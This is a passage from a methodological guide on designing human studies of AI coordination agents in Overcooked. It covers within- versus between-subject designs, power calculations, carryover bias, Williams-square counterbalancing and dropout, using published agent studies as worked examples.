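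In simulated tests, COLE had done better. With a human proxy as the partner, it outscored MEP on all five layouts, including Coordination Ring. When Li and colleagues paired each agent with a group of other trained agents, COLE averaged about 166 points on Coordination Ring and MEP about 125, a difference of about two soups. The proxy does not learn MEP's route, so it is as likely to get in MEP's way at the end of the game as at the beginning. An agent that changes its own route therefore has an advantage with the proxy, but that advantage may disappear with a person, who can learn to stay out of the agent's way.

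The reversal fits this account but does not prove it. Proxies differ from people in other ways, and Li and colleagues note that the small amount of human data limits how well their proxy plays. MEP's lead was also small, and with four rivals only about 32 of the 130 participants would have played with MEP, so chance may have contributed to the reversal. Most importantly, the explanation rests on looking through recorded games. The researchers did not report how many people changed direction or when, and they did not test the explanation statistically, though their recordings would have let them. If people were learning MEP's route, collisions with MEP should have become rarer during the minute, and collisions with COLE should have declined less.

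Li and colleagues treat the high ratings for MEP on this layout as a misconception, since people gave the agent credit for a fixed habit. That seems a little harsh, because a partner whose route people can predict after a few seconds is easier to work with, and the scores agreed with the ratings. But the result is poor evidence that MEP learned to adjust to strangers from its diversity objective. Despite MEP's high ratings on this layout, participants who had played with both agents tended to prefer COLE at the end of the session, with an average of 0.68 on a scale where 0 means MEP, 1 means COLE and 0.5 means no preference.

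### Which agent gains from each change

Accommodation causes a different problem when participants have more episodes to adjust to one agent than to the other. In the earlier example, five episodes with agent A and three with agent B would be enough to erase B's early lead. This imbalance can arise by accident, for instance when participants drop out partway or are randomly assigned the same agent twice. Practice games can also favour one agent. Li and colleagues let participants practise with a human proxy before the study, which may have given a small advantage to any agent that plays like the proxy.

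Carryover can also distort the comparison. Suppose that avoiding MEP on Coordination Ring leaves people with a habit that lowers COLE's score by 20 points in the next game, while meeting COLE first does not lower MEP's. If the order is random, half the participants meet MEP first, so COLE's average falls by 10 points, which could reverse a close result. Randomising the order cancels carryover only when each agent lowers the other's score by the same amount. Nikolaidis and colleagues avoided the issue by giving each person only one version of the robot, since what people learned from one would have affected how they worked with the next.

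Fatigue probably does not lower every agent's scores by the same amount. In the toy calculation, when a tired person's contribution drops from 3 dishes back to 1, the weak agent's score falls by two dishes and the strong agent's stays the same. Exclusion rules do little about this. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* removed people who were inactive at least 97.5% of the time, but a participant who had merely stopped trying very hard would have stayed in the data.

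The table gives the direction of each bias in a study that is meant to compare first-contact scores.

| What happens | Effect on scores | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| A capable agent does most of the work | Its scores stay flat while the person improves | Later episodes shrink its lead over an agent that depends on the person |
| People easily learn a rigid agent's habits | Its scores rise, sometimes within the first minute | Favours the rigid agent over one that adjusts to people |
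| People play more episodes with one agent than with another | They accommodate more to the agent they have played with longer | Favours the agent with more episodes |
| A habit learned with one agent clashes with the next | The next agent's early scores fall | Counts against the later agent, and random order cancels this only if the harm is equal both ways |
| People get tired or bored | Scores fall late in the session, most of all with agents that need the person's help | Counts against agents met late, and favours capable agents over dependent ones |

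## Choosing between one agent per person and several agents per person

Researchers can rule out carryover from one agent to another by giving each participant a single agent. In this between-subject design, they compare groups of people who play with different agents. In a within-subject design, each participant plays with every agent, and researchers compare each person's scores across agents.

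Most of the Overcooked studies described so far are within-subject. Experimental economists more often use between-subject designs. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, cites a survey of two volumes of the journal *Experimental Economics* in which 41 of 58 studies did so. The main attraction of a within-subject study is that it needs far fewer people.

### How many people each design needs

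Suppose N people take part in total, and each plays one episode with each agent they meet. People differ in skill, which makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 dishes. Each person's score also varies by luck from one episode to the next, with a standard deviation of 2 dishes. The variances are therefore 9 and 4. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out practice and carryover for now.

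In the within-subject study, the researcher subtracts each person's score with agent A from their score with agent B. A skilled player's advantage raises both scores equally, so it cancels. Only the luck of two episodes is left, with variance 4 + 4 = 8. The mean difference over N people therefore has variance

8/N.

In the between-subject study, N/2 people play with each agent, and nothing cancels. A single score has variance 9 + 4 = 13, so each agent's mean has variance 13/(N/2) = 26/N. The difference between the two means has variance

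26/N + 26/N = 52/N.

Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when the difference is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power). The required number of people is N = 2.80² × V/d², where V is 8 or 52 and d is the true difference in dishes.

| True difference | People needed, within-subject | People needed, between-subject |
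|---|---|---|
| 0.5 dishes | 251 | 1,631 |
| 1 dish | 63 | 408 |
| 2 dishes | 16 | 102 |

The between-subject study needs 6.5 times as many people as the within-subject study. The ratio is between four and eight in some cases, according to List. In general it is 2/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between two scores from the same person. Here r is 9/13, or about 0.69. Even with r = 0, the between-subject study needs twice as many people, because each person supplies one score instead of two.

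The correlation r may be well below 0.69. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) found a median of 0.27 across 30 outcomes from social-science experiments. With that correlation and the same total variance, the within-subject study would need about 149 people instead of 63. People may also differ in which agent suits them. If the true gap between B and A varies across people with a standard deviation of 2 dishes, the variance of the difference rises from 8/N to 12/N, and the study needs about 94 people instead of 63.

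The comparison also puts the between-subject design at a slight disadvantage, because its participants play half as much. If they each played two episodes with their one agent, the study would need about 345 people instead of 408, but it would measure an average over two exposures instead of a first-contact score. Each additional episode reduces the required number of people by less, because more episodes average out luck but not differences between people, and even with unlimited episodes the study would need about 282 people.

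Participants' total time is a fairer measure of what each design requires than the number of participants. If instructions and a tutorial take 10 minutes and each episode with its questionnaire takes 5, the between-subject study uses 102 hours of participants' time, about five times the 21 hours used by the within-subject study.

Having each person play with every agent reduces the number of participants needed, and the reduction grows with the number of agents. Comparing six agents takes 1,224 people if each person plays with only one agent (204 per agent), but 63 if each person plays with all six. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested six agents with 73 people. If each person had played with only one agent, there would have been about 12 people per agent.

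### What one person's two scores can show

List gives another reason to collect both scores from the same person. The two scores can show who benefits, as well as the average benefit. In his example, a field experiment, men and women bargained with the same sports-card dealers. When only the first offers from six dealers were compared, women's prices averaged $1.67 more than men's. When both offers from every dealer were included, the difference was $10, and three of the six had quoted the woman a higher price.

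An Overcooked researcher might likewise want to know how many people do better with B than with A, but one episode with each agent is too noisy to tell. Suppose every person would average 2 more dishes with B. The difference between two episodes has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 dishes, so roughly 24% of participants would still score higher with A by chance. A researcher could wrongly conclude that A suits a quarter of people, even though everyone does better with B on average. Finding out who benefits takes several episodes per agent, which introduces accommodation and fatigue.

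### What order does to the two scores

In this example, practice adds 1 dish to a person's score with the second agent they play with, and B's true advantage over A is 2 dishes. A's expected score when people play with it first is m.

| Order | A's score | B's score | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | m | m + 2 + 1 | 3 |
| B, then A | m + 1 | m + 2 | 1 |

B appears to lead by 3 dishes if everyone meets A first, but by only 1 if everyone meets B first. Both estimates are wrong, and recruiting more people makes them more precise without correcting the error.

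The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means assigning orders so that each agent appears equally often in each position. Half the participants meet A first and half meet B first, and the average of the two leads is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the true value. The practice effect cancels out, so the researcher does not need to know its size.

The two orders need equal weight. If 40 of 60 participants meet A first, a plain average over participants gives a lead of 2.33. The researcher can fix this by calculating the lead for each order and then averaging the two results.

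### Why unequal carryover survives counterbalancing

Practice cancelled because it added the same amount to both agents. Carryover may not. Let c_A be what playing with A first adds to B's score, and c_B what playing with B first adds to A's score. Either can be negative. B's apparent lead is then

- 2 + 1 + c_A for people who meet A first,
- 2 − 1 − c_B for people who meet B first.

The average is

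2 + (c_A − c_B)/2.

Suppose people who have got used to A's clockwise route later collide with B, so c_A = −1. Suppose also that B is an easy partner that leaves people time to learn the kitchen, which helps them later with A, so c_B = +1. B then appears to lead by 2 dishes in one order and 0 in the other. The balanced estimate is 1, half the true lead.

Liu and Zhang prove this result in a general form that allows carryover to differ from person to person. The balanced estimate equals the true effect plus half the carryover gap (here, c_A − c_B). Carryover does not bias the estimate if its average size is the same in both directions. Otherwise, adding participants does not reduce the bias.

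Psychologists call the unequal case asymmetric transfer. The psychologist E. C. Poulton warned against within-subject designs partly for this reason. In experiments that combined mild heat with a second stress, such as noise or a night without sleep, people's scores in the control condition could depend on which second stress they also underwent, and this sometimes reversed the sign of an effect. Similarly, in Overcooked, an FCP agent's average score in a within-subject study depends partly on which other agents its human partners had just played with, so it may not be comparable with an FCP average from another study.

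*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) provides direct evidence that people carry expectations from one encounter with an AI to the next. In the experiment, 240 people each worked with an AI on three tasks and estimated its accuracy as they went. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 points higher. The experiment measured beliefs, so it does not show that carryover changes team scores. But if expectations affect how people play, the effect will probably be unequal whenever one agent is better than the other, because people who have just played with the better agent will expect more of the next one.

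Carryover can favour an adaptive agent. If B adjusts to whatever habits a person brings, c_A will be close to zero. If A is also rigid and clashes with habits that people formed with B, c_B will be negative, and the balanced estimate will exaggerate B's lead. The MEP and COLE example in the previous section showed the opposite effect, with habits learned with the rigid agent hurting the flexible one. It is hard to predict which agent carryover will favour without watching people play.

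Unequal effects can also arise without any conflict between habits. In the earlier toy calculation with a strong and a weak agent, suppose one episode of practice with either agent raises the person's own contribution from 1 dish to 2. With the strong agent, the team makes 6 dishes, the kitchen's maximum, in either position. With the weak agent, it makes 3 when that agent comes first and 4 when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives the strong agent a lead of 2.5 dishes, although its lead with beginners is 3. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, describes this as a limit of counterbalancing. If a treatment's effect changes with practice, the average mixes the effect with that interaction.

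### Why flat scores across positions are not enough

Researchers sometimes check for order effects by comparing average scores in the first, second and third positions. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 81 people played three negotiation games, each with a different kind of AI assistance, in counterbalanced order. Their average scaled surplus was 0.556 in the first game, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the counterbalancing worked.

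The check can detect average practice or fatigue, but not the carryover that biases a comparison. In the earlier example with c_A = −1 and c_B = +1, but without the practice effect, people who meet A first score m and then m + 1, and people who meet B first score m + 2 and then m + 1. The average is m + 1 in both positions, so there seems to be no order effect, yet the balanced estimate is still 1 dish instead of 2. This happens because the average change between positions depends on the sum of c_A and c_B, while the bias depends on their difference. Some tests do target the difference, but they have their own problems, which are better discussed with the analysis of scores.

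*The Convention Gap* (2026) compares three types of AI partner partly by pairing scores from people who had played with more than one of them. The paper acknowledges that pairing removes stable differences between those people but not the effects of learning, order and carryover. Participants also decided how long to keep playing, and the median was two games, so anyone who stayed long enough to meet every partner may have been unusually keen.

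Dropout matters less in a short paid session, but it can still bias a within-subject comparison. List identifies three extra assumptions for these designs: everyone stays to the end, outcomes do not change merely with time, and earlier or later treatments do not affect the current one. Counterbalancing helps with changes over time, but it doesn't replace the missing data when a participant gets annoyed, quits after one game with A, and never plays with B.

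### How much bias is worth accepting

A within-subject estimate may be precise and biased, while a between-subject estimate is unbiased but noisy. One way to compare them is by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. If b is the bias from unequal carryover, the mean squared error is

- 8/N + b² for the within-subject design,
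- 52/N for the between-subject design.

The between-subject design has the smaller error once 44/N is less than b², that is, once N exceeds 44/b².

| Size of c_A − c_B | Bias b | Between-subject is more accurate once N exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 dishes | 0.25 | 704 |
| 1 dish | 0.5 | 176 |
| 2 dishes | 1 | 44 |

With a bias of 1 dish, a study of 60 people is already more accurate if each person gets one agent, though neither design would be good at that size. The typical error would be about 0.9 dishes with one agent per person and 1.1 with several. With a bias of 0.25 dishes, giving each person several agents remains more accurate up to 704 people, which is more than any of the Overcooked studies described here recruited.

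Liu and Zhang estimated carryover in eight published papers with significant results. The absolute value of the carryover gap averaged about 35% of the estimated effect. For a 1-dish lead, this would mean a bias of about 0.18 dishes, and the within-subject design would be more accurate with up to about 1,400 people. The 35% is probably too high for those papers, since noise in the estimates inflates an average of absolute values. But it may be too low for Overcooked, where people can learn a habit with one agent, such as circling the kitchen clockwise, and keep it with the next. The papers are social-science experiments, where a participant might answer two versions of a question and would not learn habits of this kind.

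Mean squared error also understates the risk that carryover will produce a false positive. If A and B are equally good on first contact but unequal carryover creates a bias of 1 dish, a within-subject study of 63 people has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Smaller biases matter more as a study grows. With a bias of 0.25 dishes, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true difference about 89% of the time with 63 people, but only about 58% of the time with 400. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) adds that carryover can produce false positives when it exaggerates an effect, and makes a real effect harder to detect when it shrinks it.

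A within-subject study contains a smaller between-subject one. In the first episode, nobody has worked with another agent yet, so comparing the people who started with A to those who started with B gives an estimate free of carryover. Liu and Zhang therefore advise researchers to collect the second score anyway, since doing so often takes few extra resources and the first score can still be used alone. However, the first-episode comparison is weak if the study recruited only enough people for the paired comparison. With 63 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.5 dishes or more.

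The first episode is also free of order effects only if expectations about what comes later don't change how participants behave in it. Someone who knows that a bonus depends on the better of two games may treat the first as a warm-up. List suggests not telling participants what is coming until they reach it.

### Matching the design to the claim

So far the aim has been to estimate one fixed difference between A and B. Greenwald instead chooses the design according to the level of practice the researcher cares about. In his example, people try to track a moving target while hearing noise at 75, 90 or 105 decibels. If the question is how noise affects people with minimal practice, he considers a between-subject design necessary, because in a within-subject design two of each person's three scores come after practice. If the question is about highly skilled people, participants can practise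 until they stop improving and then try every noise level in a balanced order. If the question is how the effect of noise changes with practice, the researcher should measure each person repeatedly as they practise under one noise level.

These cases roughly match the first-contact score, the practised score and the rate of improvement, except that an agent, unlike noise, has habits to learn. An Overcooked player can practise the game beforehand until their skill levels off, but they still have to adapt to each new agent from scratch. Prior practice therefore makes a within-subject comparison of first-contact scores more defensible, because participants are then new only to the agent. Greenwald's strict rule still applies if the claim is about people who have never played before.

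A within-subject design is less attractive for measuring practised scores. By the eighth episode with A, a person has had plenty of time to form habits that could interfere with B, and playing eight episodes with each of several agents may tire them. One agent per person is usually better for measuring rates of improvement, for the same reason that Nikolaidis and colleagues gave each person only one version of their robot.

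Greenwald also answers Poulton, who thought that researchers should ordinarily avoid within-subject designs or back them up with between-subject results. Greenwald argues that a between-subject design doesn't remove context, because the single treatment each person sees is itself a context. Sometimes the better design is the one that resembles the setting the researcher wants to describe. A within-subject study is closer to the experience of someone who plays online with a different agent every evening and brings habits from one to the next, while a between-subject study is closer to that of someone whose employer supplies one assistant for a year.

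Seeing several treatments can also make people more sensitive to the differences between them, which Greenwald calls sensitization. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy that List describes, people judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of those who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. List recommends Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn's 2012 discussion of such problems. An Overcooked participant who gets a new partner every few minutes can likewise guess that the study is about the partners, and may start testing them instead of cooking.

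A break between treatments is the standard way to reduce carryover in drug trials. Researchers can calculate how long a drug stays in the blood, but they have no similar way to work out how long a habit learned in a kitchen will last. A day's break between agents may weaken the urge to circle clockwise, but people will probably still remember the counter trick, and some won't return.

### A mixed design: the TALENTS study

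Researchers can vary one factor within people and another between them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* did this to test TALENTS, an agent that sorts partners into types learned from recorded play. During a game, TALENTS keeps checking which type best predicts the person's actions and adjusts its play to match.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 119 participants to one of three layouts. After a single-player tutorial, each person played three four-minute games on that layout, one with each agent, in random order. The other two agents were GAMMA, which trains with partners produced by a generative model, and a best-response agent trained directly with a population. Agent type therefore varied within people and layout varied between them. The session took about 30 minutes. Testing every agent on every layout would have required each person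 to play nine games instead of three.

Agent type had a significant effect on team score (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents. The F value implies that agent type explained about 6.5% of the variation left after removing stable differences between people. With three layouts and three agents, the second number in brackets equals 2(N − 3), where N is the number of people analysed, so about 86 people remained after the researchers removed games by inactive participants. For the ratings, the corresponding number is 122, which gives about 64 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks.

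If people were more likely to stop playing with an agent they found frustrating, these exclusions would make that agent look better than it was. Everyone played all three games in the same kitchen and had eight minutes' experience of it by the third. The random order keeps this practice from systematically favoring any agent, but it does not remove unequal carryover. People who had just learned to work around the best-response agent may have found TALENTS easy to play with, since it adapts to their habits, while those who had just played with TALENTS may have expected the best-response agent to adapt too.

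Analyzing only the first games would avoid this, but only about 29 people would have started with each agent, spread over three kitchens. With the standard deviations of the worked example, a comparison with 29 people per agent could reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.7 dishes. A fully between-subjects study would therefore hardly have been practical with the same number of people.

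The overall effect also averages over the layouts, so TALENTS could have done better with people overall but worse on one layout. In simulated tests with the kind of training population used in the human study, it scored higher than the best-response agent on every layout except Forced Coordination, where it scored about 57 points and the best-response agent about 79. The result is good evidence that TALENTS did better on average when people met these three agents in random order, but weaker evidence about how it would do with someone who had met no other agent.

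### A rule for choosing

Researchers should give each person one agent if the claim is about complete beginners or about improvement over many episodes. For other claims, they can start by working out how many people they can afford and how large a bias that number can tolerate. Writing σ_p for the standard deviation between people and σ_e for the one between episodes, the within-subject design is more accurate as long as the bias is smaller than

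√[(4σ_p² + 2σ_e²)/N].

With the numbers used here and 100 people, the limit is 0.66 dishes, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 dishes between c_A and c_B. A small pilot can give rough values for σ_p and σ_e, but not for carryover, because with 40 people the standard error of c_A − c_B would be about 2 dishes. Researchers can learn more about carryover by watching the pilot games to see whether people keep following one agent's habits after they switch to the other. If they do, and this lowers their score by more than a dish in one direction only, the researchers should recruit enough people for a between-subject study or narrow the claim to people who switch between agents. If they don't, the within-subject design is better. Each agent should come first for half the participants, so that the researchers can also report the first episodes separately.

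## Planning practice and the order of agents and layouts

After deciding how many agents each person will meet, researchers choose what participants practise, the order in which they meet the agents and kitchen layouts, and what they learn about their partners. Each of these decisions can favour one agent over another.

### Practice alone or with a partner

Participants who practice alone learn the controls without learning a partner's habits. Sarkar and colleagues had participants play two games alone in each kitchen before playing with any agents there. The solo scores also served as a baseline for how many dishes a person can serve unaided. Solo practice doesn't work in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, so participants have to learn the controls in a different kitchen.

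Solo practice can favor some agents over others. Someone who has only cooked alone is used to doing every job and never giving way. These habits probably suit an agent that keeps clear of people better than one that expects help.

In the *NestRL* study, each team had to agree on a recipe without talking, which nobody can practise alone. Biswas and colleagues therefore gave participants one practice episode and two five-episode trial rounds with rule-based agents, and warned them that the AI might prefer a different recipe. Each episode lasted 40 seconds, so participants practised for over seven minutes before a test of about 13 minutes.

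A practice partner can also teach a convention that suits one of the tested agents. In the earlier invented example, the team serves 4 dishes in its first episode with the rigid agent A and 6 in its second, while agent B starts at 6. If the practice partner behaves like A, participants already know A's route when they begin their first scored episode with it. They then serve about 6 dishes, which eliminates B's first-episode lead of two dishes.

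Whether the practice partner leads or follows may matter as much as the route it takes. If the partner always insists on its own recipe, participants learn to give in, which helps any tested agent that leads. A partner that always follows teaches them to insist, which helps an agent that follows. Researchers can reduce this bias by using a practice partner with different habits in each game. They should not take these partners from the population used to train one of the tested agents.

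### How much practice, and in which kitchen

A fixed amount of practice is easy to run and describe, but it leaves people at different skill levels. Researchers can instead have participants practice until they meet a standard, such as serving two soups alone in each of two consecutive games. Requiring two games makes it less likely that someone passes by luck. A standard reduces noise by making participants more alike in skill, but slow learners take longer and some never reach it. If researchers exclude those people, the results apply only to people who learn the game quickly.

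In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, participants could practise for as long as they wanted. The game waited for every player's move before advancing, so slow typists lost no steps. Participants practised in Pipeline, a kitchen with a long chain of hand-overs, or in Asymmetric Advantages, and later played both in the test. The first test kitchen was Forced Coordination, where they had not practised, so they had to learn it while playing with their first partner and already knew it when they met the second.

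Practising in the test kitchen removes most of this layout learning from the scored games. Practising elsewhere, as participants in the *CooT* study did in an unscored warm-up, teaches little more than the controls. After two solo games in the test kitchen, however, participants are no longer beginners, so their scores are weak evidence of how people who have never played would perform.

### Orders for four agents

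Researchers can draw a random order for each participant, use every possible order equally often, or use a smaller set of orders with useful properties.

Full counterbalancing uses every order equally often, so each agent fills every position and follows every other agent equally often. But the number of orders soon exceeds the number of participants as agents are added.

| Agents | All possible orders | Latin square | Williams design |
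|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 6 |

A Latin square uses as many orders as there are agents, and each agent appears once in each position. The simplest one for four agents shifts everyone along by one place:

1 2 3 4
2 3 4 1
3 4 1 2
4 1 2 3

This square balances the position of each agent but not which agent comes before it. Agent 2 comes straight after agent 1 in three of the four orders, while agents 3 and 4 never do. Suppose agent 1 leaves people with a habit that lowers the next agent's score by one dish. Agent 2's average then falls by 0.75 dishes, while the averages of agents 3 and 4 don't change. Agent 2 therefore looks worse than agents 3 and 4, even though they may be no better.

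Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described squares that balance neighbours too. The Williams square for four agents is:

| Sequence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| II | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| III | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| IV | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each column contains 1, 2, 3 and 4 once, so each agent fills each position once. To check the neighbours, list each pair in the order in which people meet them:

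- Sequence I: 1→2, 2→4, 4→3
- Sequence II: 2→3, 3→1, 1→4
- Sequence III: 3→4, 4→2, 2→1
- Sequence IV: 4→1, 1→3, 3→2

Four agents form twelve ordered pairs, and each appears exactly once.

Each row of the square after the first adds one to every number in the row above, with 1 coming after 4. In the first row, the step from 1 to 2 is one place, from 2 to 4 is two, and from 4 round to 3 is three. Because these steps are all different, each agent is followed exactly once by each of the other three across the four rows.

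With this square, agent 1's bad habit lowers the scores of agents 2, 3 and 4 by a quarter of a dish each, so comparisons among those three are fair. Agent 1 never follows itself, so it still has an advantage of a quarter of a dish over the others. Counterbalancing cannot remove this unequal carryover, whichever order is used.

A Williams square balances only which agent comes immediately before each other agent. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, a page from a statistics course, explains that researchers usually ignore longer carryover because it tends to be negligible when immediate carryover is negligible. However, a habit of circling clockwise, learned with one agent, might last through the next two. Williams also gives designs that balance all the earlier treatments when the number of treatments is a prime or a power of a prime. For four agents, such a design would need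 12 orders instead of 4.

### An odd number of agents

With five agents, the same method gives a first row of 1 2 5 3 4. The steps are one, three, three and one, so each agent is followed twice by two of the others and never by the remaining two. A second square, with each row reversed, adds the missing steps of two and four. Together the two squares contain ten orders, in which every agent follows every other agent twice.

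A study with three agents also needs two squares, which together contain all six possible orders. A study with six agents needs only six orders. Adding a sixth agent to a study of five, perhaps a self-play baseline, therefore reduces the number of orders from ten to six, but each participant has to play with one more agent.

The number of participants should be a multiple of the number of orders. *Beyond Partner Diversity* randomised the order of three partners for the ten people who played individually. Ten people cannot be divided equally among the six possible orders, and with randomisation there is about a 5% chance that at least one partner never comes first.

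One result from that study is hard to explain by order effects. In Pipeline, people scored 251.4 points on average with IBTS, the paper's own agent, and 173.7 with GAMMA. The corrected p-value of 0.0039 is the smallest the study's test can give for ten people and two comparisons, so all ten must have scored higher with IBTS. General practice alone could explain this only if all ten had played with GAMMA first, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance under random ordering.

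### Random order in the CooT study

*CooT* tested an agent of the same name that adjusts its play to a partner based on their last five episodes together. It compared this agent with HSP, MEP and BC. BC is a network trained to imitate the moves of agents that had each learned to suit a particular partner. Thirty-six people played eight consecutive episodes of Coordination Ring with each agent. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT, 53.0 with MEP, 51.0 with BC and 40.5 with HSP, and half picked CooT as the best partner.

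The order of the four agents was randomised "to eliminate ordering effects", but randomisation can't eliminate them. It gives each agent the same chance of each position, so order would favour no agent on average if the study were repeated many times. In a single study, some agents will usually come early more often than others.

With 36 people and four agents, each agent should come first nine times. If the researchers draw each person's order independently, the standard deviation of that count is 2.6, so six or twelve would not be surprising. The chance that every agent comes first exactly nine times is about 0.5%. Assigning nine people to each of the four sequences in a Williams square guarantees that result.

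The difference between two agents' average positions has a standard deviation of about 0.3 blocks. If practice added 10 points per block, an imbalance of one standard deviation would shift the difference between two agents' scores by about 3 points. CooT led MEP by 10.5 points. For practice to produce that whole lead, CooT's average position would have to be more than a block later than MEP's, which is over three standard deviations from an even split. Chance imbalance is therefore unlikely to explain CooT's lead, though it matters more for the 2-point difference between MEP and BC.

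Unequal carryover is harder to dismiss, and participants' comments suggest that people carried habits from one agent to the next. One participant wrote about placing onions on the middle counter with CooT, HSP and BC. Another tried to use the middle counter with two agents in turn and complained that neither could use it properly. Such habits could favour an adaptive agent like CooT.

### Assigning people to sequences

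Researchers can keep group sizes nearly equal throughout a study by assigning participants in batches. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) assigned participants to three versions of an Overcooked agent's explanations in batches of six, with two people per version in each batch. The same method works for sequences. For every four people who arrive, the researcher shuffles the four rows of the Williams square and gives each person one. If recruitment stops early, the counts differ by at most one. Batches also prevent all the evening participants from ending up in the same sequence.

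The R function documented in *Construction of Williams Designs* (R Documentation) generates one Latin square for an even number of treatments and two for an odd number. The researcher then randomly assigns each agent a treatment number.

"Counterbalanced" could mean any of these designs, or just alternating between two orders, so a paper should list the sequences and report how many people completed each.

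### When people drop out

*Universally optimal crossover designs under subject dropout* (2013) quotes an earlier paper's estimate that dropout rates of 5% to 10% are not uncommon and that rates of 25% occur in some fields. Excluding inactive participants affects balance in the same way as dropout.

Suppose a study assigns 24 people to the Williams square, six per sequence, and two people in sequence I leave before their last game. Agent 3 then has four games in fourth position instead of six, so its average position falls from 2.5 to 2.36, while the other agents stay at 2.5. If practice adds one dish per game, this lowers agent 3's average score by about 0.14 dishes relative to the other agents. Also, only four people, instead of six, play with agent 3 straight after agent 4.

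The damage can be much worse if everybody misses the last game, perhaps because sessions overrun. According to *Uniformly Balanced Repeated Measurements Designs in the Presence of Subject Dropout* (2007), a four-treatment Williams square then becomes disconnected, which means that the data can no longer separate some of the effects. It is easy to construct an example. Let *m* be the usual score, and suppose that all of the following are true:

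- Agent 1 is worth one dish more than agents 2 and 4, and agent 3 one dish less.
- Playing with agent 1 or 2 adds a dish to the next game, and playing with agent 3 or 4 takes one away.
- The people in sequence I happen to be one dish weaker than average, and those in sequence III one dish stronger.

People in sequence I play with agents 1, 2 and 4. Their expected scores are *m* − 1 + 1, then *m* − 1 + 0 + 1, then *m* − 1 + 0 + 1, which all equal *m*. The other three sequences also give *m* in every game. These are the same scores we would expect if all four agents were equal and there were no carryover, although agents 1 and 3 differ by two dishes.

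Random assignment makes such a difference in skill between sequences unlikely in a large study, so comparing people's first games would still give some information. But comparisons within people, the main reason for using this design, could no longer separate the agents' effects from their carryover.

Using more than one square can protect against this. Godolphin and Godolphin, in *Robustness of crossover trials against subject drop-out*, look for designs in which the comparisons can still be estimated after participants drop out, and find that combinations of two or more squares can meet this requirement. In the example, half the participants can be given a second Williams square in which agents 2 and 3 have swapped numbers. All the differences between agents can then be estimated even if nobody plays the last game, but the study needs eight sequences instead of four.

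Replacing each person who leaves with a new one in the same sequence restores the number of people in each sequence. It doesn't remove the bias if people left because an agent annoyed them, since their replacements stayed partly because they were more patient.

### Three kinds of help in every order

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, used full counterbalancing outside Overcooked. Twelve people made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task three times, once with no instructions, once with paper instructions and once with an AI that guided them through a headset. The researchers used all six orders of the three conditions and assigned people to them at random.

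They also reported success rates separately by which condition people had tried first.

| Condition | On the first attempt | After starting unassisted | After starting with paper | After starting with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 20% | – | 50% | 67% |
| Paper | 29% | 60% | – | 75% |
| AI | 70% | 100% | 80% | – |

People did far better without help once they had done the task with help, and somewhat better still if the help had come from the AI. Counterbalancing spreads this learning over the conditions but does not cancel it. On first attempts, people did 50 percentage points better with the AI than without help. If each column counts equally, the averages over all attempts are 83% with the AI and 46% without help, a difference of about 38 points. Most of the learning helps the unassisted condition, because people remember the instructions they were given earlier. The average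 therefore understates how much the AI helps beginners.

The percentages are rough because they come from few attempts. Twelve people doing four tasks make 48 first attempts, or 16 per condition if the groups are equal. Every first-attempt rate would then be a multiple of 6.25%, but none of the three rates is. Either the groups were unequal or the calculation left out some attempts, so the results lack the planned balance. The comparison of unassisted success after paper and after AI is also based on few attempts, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

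### A human expert who always came last

In an older study, Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play online with four agents in random order, for two 40-second rounds with each. In the Coordination Ring layout, participants served an average of 3.68 dishes with CoMeDi, 2.48 with an agent trained without mixed-play, 2.24 with one trained to vary its actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent.

To compare these scores with human performance, the researchers asked eight other people to play with all the AI agents and then, in person, with an expert. The expert's teams averaged 3.25 dishes, significantly fewer than CoMeDi's (p = 0.045), and the researchers concluded that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance.

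People had always practised before they played with the expert, but they played with CoMeDi at every stage of practice. Practice should have raised the expert's scores, so on its own it would make CoMeDi's lead look too small. Fatigue, or habits that people had formed with the agents, could have lowered the expert's scores. The eight also differed from the 25 in how they came to the study and where they played, and eight is a small sample. The result is encouraging for CoMeDi, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with an expert when people play with both at the same point in the session.

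Sarkar and colleagues could have treated the expert as a fifth partner and used the ten sequences of a Williams design. The expert would have had to be available throughout every session, which may be why they did not.

### Playing in blocks or switching every episode

When people play several episodes with each agent, researchers can group the episodes into blocks by agent (A A A B B B) or interleave them (A B A B A B).

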